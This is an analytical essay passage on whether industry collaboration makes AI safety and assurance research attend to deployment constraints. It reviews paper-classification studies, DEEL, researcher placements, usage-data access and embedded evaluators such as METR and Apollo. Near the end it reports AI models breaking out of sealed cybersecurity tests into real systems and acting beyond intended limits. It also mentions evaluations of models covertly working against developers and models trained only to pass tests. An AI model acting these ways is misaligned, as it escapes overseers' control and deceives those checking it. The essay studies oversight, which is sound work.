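The gap between companies and universities comes mainly from medicine, misinformation and finance. Companies published on accuracy at twice the rate of universities. False statements and faulty code are common problems for companies that sell chatbots or coding assistants, so the higher rate is some evidence that companies study problems that affect their products.

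The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers, many of which are unrelated to safety. The listed areas make up a larger share of safety research, about 16%. Strauss and colleagues classified about two-fifths of the papers in these areas as safety or reliability research, or roughly 110 of about 690 safety papers.

### What the keyword counts can show

The finding also depends on how Strauss and colleagues chose and sorted the papers. They hand-picked prominent institutions. The universities are all leading American ones, and the five companies all develop AI models. None of the companies is primarily a bank, hospital or carmaker that has to fit someone else's model into its own work, so the results do not show what a typical company author contributes.

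A language model assigned each safety paper to just one of eight categories by title and abstract, and Strauss and colleagues do not report comparing its choices with human judgements. It put some papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, under alignment, although the definition of post-deployment risks also included sycophancy. Strauss and colleagues noticed this and counted such papers separately by keyword.

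The keywords identify papers on deployment topics, which do not necessarily study deployment constraints. A paper that tests a model on exam questions counts as medical research if its abstract mentions "clinicians", even if no clinician used the model. A paper that measures whether a safety filter is fast enough for a product with heavy traffic does not count unless its title or abstract contains one of the listed words. The AI Disclosures Project, the researchers' organisation, overstated the finding when it presented the 4% as the share of papers that address real-world deployment impacts.

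Strauss and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the study in 2026. It uses the same papers, so it is not a second test of the finding.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides more recent data, from 69,290 papers at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva argues that AI safety research neglects harm to Black people. Of the 2,182 papers that a language model classified as safety research, 94% relied on automated metrics. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics.

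The study does not separate company papers from academic ones, but 94% of the papers relied on automated metrics, which limits how much the two groups could differ. If companies had authors on 35% of the safety papers, as they did on AI preprints in 2025, at least 83% of the company papers would have relied on automated metrics, even if every paper without them came from a company.

Researchers who rely on automated metrics may still have considered deployment, since a program can time a method on the intended hardware. Silva's definition of safety also covers mainly highly capable systems. Research on the robustness of narrow or deployed models has its own category, so the 94% leaves out some of the work closest to practical use.

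### What companies have reason to study

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to explain companies' choice of topics. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about better ways to train models on human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. None of the 80 focused mainly on risks from several AI systems interacting.

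For each topic, Delaney and colleagues considered whether research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback does well on all three. Researchers first developed it for safety, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend customers. Research on preventing models from seeking power is less attractive to companies, because the resulting restrictions could make a model worse at long, independent tasks.

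The analysis suggests that company authors will make research practical when it benefits their own products. A company has good reason to find a training method that is cheap and reliable enough to use, but less reason to publish a study of how its product misleads customers. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies could design evaluations that suit their working methods and reflect technical details outsiders cannot see, but could also design evaluations that look rigorous and are easy to pass.

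Delaney and colleagues assessed the incentives themselves, and those incentives do not fully explain the findings. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, which may reflect that company's history and values more than commercial pressure. The study also excluded research on reducing risks from systems already in use, so its 80 papers cannot show how much attention companies gave to deployment.

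Strauss and colleagues' data continue for eight more months, to March 2025, and show a similar emphasis on alignment. The two studies are not independent, however, because Strauss and colleagues used Delaney and colleagues' list of papers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both datasets end before the use of AI agents grew rapidly, so companies' priorities may have changed since.

Companies may also influence academics' choice of topics. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as AI risks, argues that academic research has moved in the same direction as industry's because companies have the money, computing power and technical staff. Its authors say that their account of these influences is based heavily on their own perception. If they are right, comparing company papers with academic ones understates companies' influence, because that influence has shaped both.

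### Other explanations for the same pattern

Even a clear difference between company and academic papers would not show that company authors caused it. Such a difference has at least four possible explanations, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | How it could work | What to expect if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Access to systems | Company authors can use real logs, hardware and customers | Academics with the same access do equally practical work |
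| Incentives to publish | Companies hold back results that are confidential or embarrassing | Companies' internal studies are more practical than their papers |
| Choice of topic and method | Company authors prefer subjects in which full-size tests are common | The difference shrinks among papers on the same topic that use the same method |
| Selection | Companies join projects that are already practical | Project plans were more practical before the company joined |

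The evidence best supports access as the explanation, though it comes mainly from individual cases. The Kenyan trial of an AI system for clinicians needed the cooperation of Penda Health, whose staff helped write the paper. But companies can also provide access without becoming authors, as Collins Aerospace did for the verification contest. If access is what matters, adding a company employee who cannot share anything will not help, and a shared dataset or test system might help even without a company author.

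Incentives to publish could hide a benefit of working in a company. Suppose a company runs 20 tests on its live product and 20 on public benchmarks, then lets its staff publish papers on two of the product tests and 15 of the benchmark tests. Only 12% of its papers would involve a live product, although half of its research did. Outsiders would conclude that company researchers had little interest in real use.

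Topic and method could explain the larger scale of company papers in the software engineering survey, as the figures for case studies and benchmarks show. Topic and method could also explain differences between fields. In transport, for example, the demand for safety evidence attracts company authors and gives everyone involved a reason to think about deployment.

Selection is the most serious problem for the complaint, because it can create a large difference even when company authors have no effect. Suppose 40 of 100 university projects already plan to test under realistic conditions. Companies join half of those 40 and a tenth of the other 60, and no project changes its plans as a result. Of the 26 projects with a company, 20 (77%) test under realistic conditions, compared with 20 of the 74 (27%) without one. Someone comparing the finished papers would see a gap of 50 percentage points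 and might urge companies to join the remaining projects, even though this would not make those projects more practical.

This kind of selection is likely because researchers choose their partners. Maganur and Kejriwal reported a low collaboration index, which is consistent with such selection but does not show that companies prefer practical projects. Companies could even be avoiding a field because its methods are of no use to them, which would reverse the cause and effect that the complaint assumes.

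The evidence therefore does not show that a shortage of company authors causes the neglect of deployment constraints. In one field, papers written only by company authors used larger applications, which fits that explanation. Papers with both company and academic authors did so no more often than academic papers, which counts against the idea that adding a company author is enough. None of these studies measured whether papers addressed constraints such as response time, cost or staff skills, so company authors could still affect whether papers address them.

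### A study that could separate the explanations

An easy first step would be to reanalyse existing data. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues have released the information they extracted from each paper, so other researchers could compare company and academic papers of the same type and on the same application. With only about 150 rated studies, some groups would be very small, but the analysis could show whether any difference in scale remains.

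Another test would be to follow researchers who move between universities and companies, in either direction, and compare how their papers change with how the papers of colleagues who stayed change. This would control for much of the difference between individuals. However, some researchers might move because their interests had already become more practical, so the study would have to check whether their papers were changing before the move. It would also miss any work that their new employers did not let them publish.

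A randomised trial would be more convincing. A research funder could invite university teams to propose assurance projects and accept only teams willing to work with a company. Before anyone had a partner, independent assessors would record which deployment constraints each proposal addressed, and how far. The funder would then draw lots within each topic to give every project one of four arrangements:

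- *No company involvement:* the team carries out its project as proposed.
- *Access only:* a company provides usage records, the hardware its product runs on and a written list of the product's limits, but no co-author.
- *Co-author only:* a company employee joins the team and gives advice, but brings no restricted data or equipment.
- *Both:* the team gets the access and the co-author.

Drawing lots would prevent selection bias, because companies could not choose the most practical projects. Drawing them separately within each topic would keep one arrangement from getting more of the subjects in which realistic tests are easy. To counter incentives to publish only some results, every team would have to give the funder its full results, including those a company did not want to release.

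At the end, assessors who did not know which projects had access or a co-author would judge how far each project had addressed each constraint, from naming it to showing the method working in a live system. If access alone improved the results as much as access with a co-author, companies could help without supplying authors. If a co-author helped even without access, knowledge of how products work would be useful on its own.

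The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose 20% of projects without a company co-author tested their methods under a real constraint, and a co-author raised this to 40%. The funder would need about 80 projects with a co-author and 80 without, or 40 in each of the four arrangements, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need many more to find out whether access and a co-author together help more than their separate effects suggest. Companies would also have to lend staff and systems to projects they had not chosen, and the companies willing to do this might be unusually open about their products.

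## Collaboration models proposed to close the gap

The complaint's fourth premise is that collaboration with industry would make assurance research more practical without making it less independent. No randomised trial has tested this, so the evidence comes from existing collaborations. The four main models are joint research programmes, researchers placed in companies, access to usage data for outside researchers, and independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. Each brings researchers closer to some deployment constraints but gives them little information about others.

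### Joint research programmes

In a joint programme, companies and research institutes agree on a set of problems and work on them for several years. DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) does this for machine learning in safety-critical systems such as aircraft. Its French members include IRT Saint Exupéry, a technology institute in Toulouse, and ANITI, the city's AI institute. Its Quebec members include the AI institute IVADO, Université Laval and CRIAQ, a consortium for aerospace research. The certification review by Tambon and colleagues came from the Canadian branch, where public research funders and aerospace companies share the cost.

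In 2021 DEEL's certification working group published *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper on the obstacles to certifying software that uses machine learning. The programme has also released free software, including Xplique, which helps explain a model's answers, and PUNCC, which adds a margin of error to a model's predictions.

PUNCC uses a technique called conformal prediction. Suppose that the pedestrian network from the earlier example draws a box around each person it sees, and that the box is sometimes too small. (The figures are again invented.)

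1. Engineers take 999 images that the network did not train on. For each one, they measure how many pixels the box would have to grow to cover the whole pedestrian.
2. They sort the 999 measurements from smallest to largest and take the 900th, which is 12 pixels.
3. On the road, the car enlarges every box by 12 pixels.

The enlarged box will then cover a new pedestrian at least 90% of the time on average, if the new images come from the same conditions as the 999. If all 999 images show clear weather, for example, the guarantee does not hold in snow. Adding a fixed margin takes almost no computing time and requires no access to the network's parameters, so the method works under two constraints that rule out many others.

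A programme like DEEL is partly protected from companies steering the research or delaying results, because several companies and public funders share the cost and general methods reveal few trade secrets. But general methods also reveal less about deployment than a test on one manufacturer's flight computer would, and the manufacturer would have more reason to keep such a test private. DEEL's researchers have been able to publish free software, but this does not prove that the tools have helped any manufacturer get a product approved.

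Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, a government-backed programme that began in 2025, paired organisations using generative AI with specialist firms that tested their products. Testers in such a scheme have to deal with the deployer's own documents, users and filters, which a general research programme can ignore. But organisations that volunteer a product for testing may choose one they expect to do well.

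### Researchers placed in companies

Researchers can also learn about a company's constraints by working there for a few weeks. Sami, Rasheed and colleagues (2026), in *Adopt-an-AI-Researcher*, tried this at a mid-sized European energy company in March and April 2025. The company asked for the study because its managers wanted to know where generative AI could be useful. It had businesses in energy trading, heating, solar and wind, and it used more than 100 information systems.

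A senior employee arranged access, identified participants and supplied internal documents. Two researchers then spent six weeks on the project:

- *Weeks 1 and 2:* they interviewed staff from nine parts of the company about their tasks, data, systems and workarounds.
- *Week 3:* they analysed the material away from the company and listed what was missing.
- *Week 4:* they returned with follow-up questions.
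- *Week 5:* they merged overlapping findings and refined their list of possible uses for AI.
- *Week 6:* they presented a ranked list to the company and revised it after hearing its comments.

The list had 41 possible uses. The researchers also built two demonstrations, one that drafts replies to customer emails for an employee to approve and one that searches internal documents.

The ranking reflects what they learned on site. Forecasting was among the needs staff mentioned most often, but it ranked fifth of six categories because the company did not yet have the necessary historical data in a usable form. Reporting ranked first and document search second because the documents already existed and employees would check the results. Someone who knew only what staff wanted would probably have started with forecasting.

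The study was about AI adoption and did not test whether any system was safe or reliable, but a similar visit could help assurance researchers. Suppose the email system drafts 2,000 replies a week, 3% of them quote the wrong tariff, and employees catch four out of five of these errors. Twelve wrong replies would reach customers each week. Researchers could estimate the 3% in a laboratory with copies of old emails, but to learn how many errors employees catch, they would have to watch people work through a full inbox.

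The approach takes fairly little time. Two researchers working about six hours a day each would together spend some 360 hours on a project over six five-day weeks. The 16 group interviews lasted about an hour and a half each and had two to five participants, so they took roughly 50 to 120 hours of staff time, not counting preparation.

There is little evidence that the approach succeeded. The researchers designed it, carried it out and judged the result themselves. They did not ask participants what they thought of it, compare it with hiring a consultant or follow what the company did with the 41 ideas. Sami and colleagues therefore claim only that the approach is feasible and initially useful.

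The company's representative was part of this study's research team, but all seven authors list Tampere University in Finland as their affiliation. A method that checks whether any author has an industry affiliation would therefore record no industry involvement.

Software engineering has evidence from more collaborations. *Characterizing industry-academia collaborations in software engineering* (Garousi et al., 2019) surveyed participants in 101 joint projects in 21 countries. In the participants' opinion, about 61% of the projects had a positive effect on the company, but people whose projects had failed may have been less willing to answer. The survey also had no comparison group of projects without a company, which would be needed to test the complaint.

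A company that hosts researchers can influence which problem they study and whom they meet, and it may start to treat them as cheap consultants. These risks matter less if the researchers are there to learn about constraints than if they are there to judge a product. The researchers could record the company's time limits, missing data and staff skills, publish them without naming the company, and leave the testing of any particular system to someone else.

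### Access to usage data

A few weeks of interviews cannot show how millions of people use a chatbot. For that, researchers need the developer's records. Strauss and colleagues, who found little research on risks after deployment, propose that companies with high-risk AI applications should provide three kinds of data through a secure connection:

- *Event logs* summarise what the system did, with protection for individual users.
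- *Traces* record the inputs, the outputs and any step at which a safety measure intervened.
- *Model records* give the version, the training method and the known limitations.

Combining them would let researchers link a change in behaviour, such as ChatGPT's excessive agreeableness after the 2025 update, to a specific model version.

Access would depend on who requested it. Verified academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand records much as a court can. The researchers' organisation, the AI Disclosures Project, calls the plan a first pass. Neither version specifies who would pay for the reviews that access requires.

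The privacy objection is serious because people tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships. The proposed protection for event logs is differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures. For example, a company reporting how many users asked about bankruptcy on a given day would first add or subtract a random number that averages about ten in size. Each person changes the true count by only one, so readers can learn almost nothing from the published figure about whether a particular person asked.

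More formally, adding or removing one person can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With Laplace noise of this size, ε is 0.1 and the factor is about 1.11. The company also has to limit the number of requests, because anyone who could request the same count repeatedly, with fresh noise each time, could average the noise away.

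An error of ten hardly matters in a count of 50,000 but makes a count of three useless. Differential privacy therefore suits research on common behaviour much better than research on rare failures, although rare failures are one of the main reasons to want usage data.

Companies also fear lawsuits because their logs may contain evidence of bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. Strauss and colleagues regard secrecy as an economically rational response to that risk. They propose legal protection, known as a safe harbour, for companies that share data in good faith and for the researchers who examine it. They base the proposal on American banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them from civil claims for doing so.

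The comparison with bank reporting works better for regulators than for academics. A bank sends its report to a government agency, and the law forbids disclosing that the report exists. Academic researchers need to publish, so a safe harbour for them would have to cover public findings. If it were too broad, it could protect a company from claims by users it had harmed. A narrower law could protect data sharing while leaving the company liable for any harm the data revealed.

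#### A pilot with Claude conversations

One developer has tried a limited form of access. Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups study conversations with its model Claude from April and May 2026. The groups were a laboratory at Stanford University, another at the University of Oxford, and METR. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, but the researchers never saw any of them. They used a tool called Anthropic Insights, which works as follows:

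1. The researchers write a fixed set of questions, such as "What task is the user working on?"
2. Claude reads each conversation and answers the questions.
3. The tool groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude describes each cluster.
4. The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or users.
5. Anthropic's staff review the remaining descriptions, and the researchers receive these with the number of conversations in each cluster.

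The researchers chose the questions and were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that could help people misuse Claude. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company paid for all the runs. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study and told the researchers why.

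The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks (work that affects others or is hard to undo) in over half of the conversations. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction and Claude assisted. These results can help researchers design tests that resemble real conversations. The Oxford group and METR had early results but had not finished their reports when Anthropic described the pilot.

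To test privacy protection, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London the clusters and $1,000 of credit for using Claude, and asked them to identify users within two weeks. They could not identify any users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially in future studies.

That change would make rare failures even harder to find. At the rate in the earlier example, one piece of fatal advice per 100,000 conversations, a sample of 250,000 would contain two or three such cases. The tool would probably discard them as too small a group.

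The results also depend on Claude's judgement of its own conversations. If a question asks Claude to name a problem in each conversation and does not allow the answer "none", Claude will name one even when there is none. Researchers cannot catch this error by reading the original conversations. They could try out questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but people use chatbots more casually there, and some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading clusters with Claude's users. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had caused such an error.

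The pilot was also slow and took a lot of staff time. Much of the work went into legal checks, privacy reviews and repeated revision of the questions. Strauss and colleagues expect that extending existing monitoring software to outside researchers would add little overhead, but that may be true only of the software. Anthropic says it does not yet know whether it can run the programme on a larger scale.

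The pilot fell well short of the tiered proposal. It had no tier for auditors or regulators, and Anthropic chose three groups it already knew. It also excluded business customers, whether they used team and enterprise plans or built Claude into their own products. A study of these conversations could therefore show how individuals use Claude, but not whether a bank's version answers quickly enough or an airline's version retrieves the current refund policy.

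### Independent evaluators inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators get much closer to a developer's work. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring them into his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a White House accord. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, but Illinois is due to require annual audits from 2028.

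#### Terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first arrangement with employee-like access on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company will generally try to share details of a model's design, after internal approval, when an assessment requires them. The METR team must keep its work from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

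Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators start with less access under the three levels the company plans. Those at the lowest level, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.

Payment for this work also varies. METR accepts none, but Anthropic will directly fund Faculty's work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Faculty is owned by the consultancy Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not appear to meet this condition.

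Publication terms were tighter earlier in the year. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could edit METR's summary of an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text.

#### What METR could publish

Two METR publications from 5 November show what deep access can achieve. They came from a project that Anthropic and METR started before the October arrangement, so they do not directly test its terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

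In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The redaction rights did not stop METR from publishing this disagreement, which is direct, if limited, evidence that an evaluator can rely on a company's cooperation and still criticise it.

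The larger report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the drawback. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the central finding was that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it more useful for other researchers to see.

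Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the risk METR was assessing. This is a reasonable argument for withholding some evidence from the public, but it does not explain why a second evaluator or a regulator could not examine the same evidence in confidence.

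#### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

| Evaluator | Subject | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable |
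| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | The first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

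Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, and the relevant logs are outside the agreed access. If OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions.

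thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they do not amount to the employee-level access that Altman had promised. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, the projects are short, and none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI describes them as a first phase, and Transluce is due to get broader access in early 2027.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

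#### Objections to embedded evaluation

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners have more power. They answer to a public authority and the bank cannot choose or remove them, whereas AI companies select their evaluators and agree the scope of their work with them.

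A legal duty such as the one planned in Illinois could prevent a company from abandoning audits after a bad result, but independence would still depend on who chose and paid the auditor. The small number of evaluators is also a problem. Reuters reports that companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This restriction would protect trade secrets, but METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few organisations could replace it.

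*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a different objection, that auditing is premature. An auditor checks claims against a standard, but developers rarely make structured claims about risk, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A company's training may have taught its models only to do well on the available tests. Evaluators then have to use their own judgement, and if they cannot publish the evidence, other researchers cannot learn from it or correct it.

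Evaluators can fairly reply that they need access to develop such standards, but this strengthens the case for publishing methods and evidence wherever possible. It is also a reason to describe early assessments as research rather than audits.

Outside testing also brings risks, so test environments need assurance too. Tom's Guide reports that Claude models broke out of supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and into real organisations' systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two testing partners' set-ups had let its models act beyond the intended limits.

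Embedded evaluation has a more basic limitation in addressing the complaint about deployment constraints, because it reveals how a developer trains, monitors and uses its own models rather than how they perform for customers. METR's assessors can learn whether AI in daily use at Anthropic speeds up research there. But they cannot see customer data, so they are poorly placed to find out how Claude performs for a hospital or an insurer.

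Embedded evaluators have to keep up with how quickly developers replace their models, a constraint that laboratory researchers can ignore. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for its September evaluation and called the result preliminary. Its review of the models of 15 July appeared 16 weeks after that date, six weeks after Opus 5.5 came out.

### Choosing between the models

The four models suit different purposes:

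| Model | Access | Independence | Cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint programmes, such as DEEL | Industrial partners' problems and expertise | Companies and public funders share control | Several years of shared funding | A white paper, reviews and free software |
| Placed researchers | Staff, documents and working practices | The host arranges access and comments on results | About 360 research hours and 50 to 120 interview hours in the energy company | One exploratory study of AI adoption, and participants' opinions of 101 software projects |
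| Usage data | Summaries of conversations in Anthropic's pilot; more in the proposal by Strauss and colleagues | Researchers choose questions and publish, but the company selects them and controls the data | Slow legal and privacy reviews; Anthropic paid for the runs | One finished study, two in progress and a successful privacy check |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems and staff, but no customer data at Anthropic | No veto over METR at Anthropic, but companies choose evaluators and can redact evidence | Specialist teams for weeks or months | Published disagreement with Anthropic, with much of the evidence redacted in a related report |

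These examples support only part of the fourth premise. They show that collaboration can reveal constraints outsiders would miss, such as the energy company's scattered data, but not that anyone then built a better assurance method as a result. To show that, researchers would have to test a method under the constraint they discovered and compare it with one designed without that knowledge.

A collaboration's independence depends more on its written terms than on whether a company is involved. METR needed OpenAI's approval for one report in June and published a disagreement with Anthropic in November. A collaboration can retain much of its independence if it gives researchers control over their conclusions, limits redactions to stated categories and lets researchers report what they could not examine. Even then, a company that chooses its evaluators can avoid the most critical ones.

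Anthropic's usage-data pilot and the embedded evaluations both run through the companies that develop the models, so neither would reveal the constraints a lender faces when it uses a purchased model.

A placement could be adapted to fill this gap. Independent researchers could spend six weeks at the lender, record its constraints and test the model in the software its staff use, with publication terms like those METR has at Anthropic. A public funder could choose and pay the researchers to reduce the lender's influence over the result. The lender would still have to agree to admit them and would run some risk of bad publicity. To persuade lenders to accept that risk, the funder could offer to publish the constraints under a pseudonym and give the lender time to fix any fault before the test results appeared.
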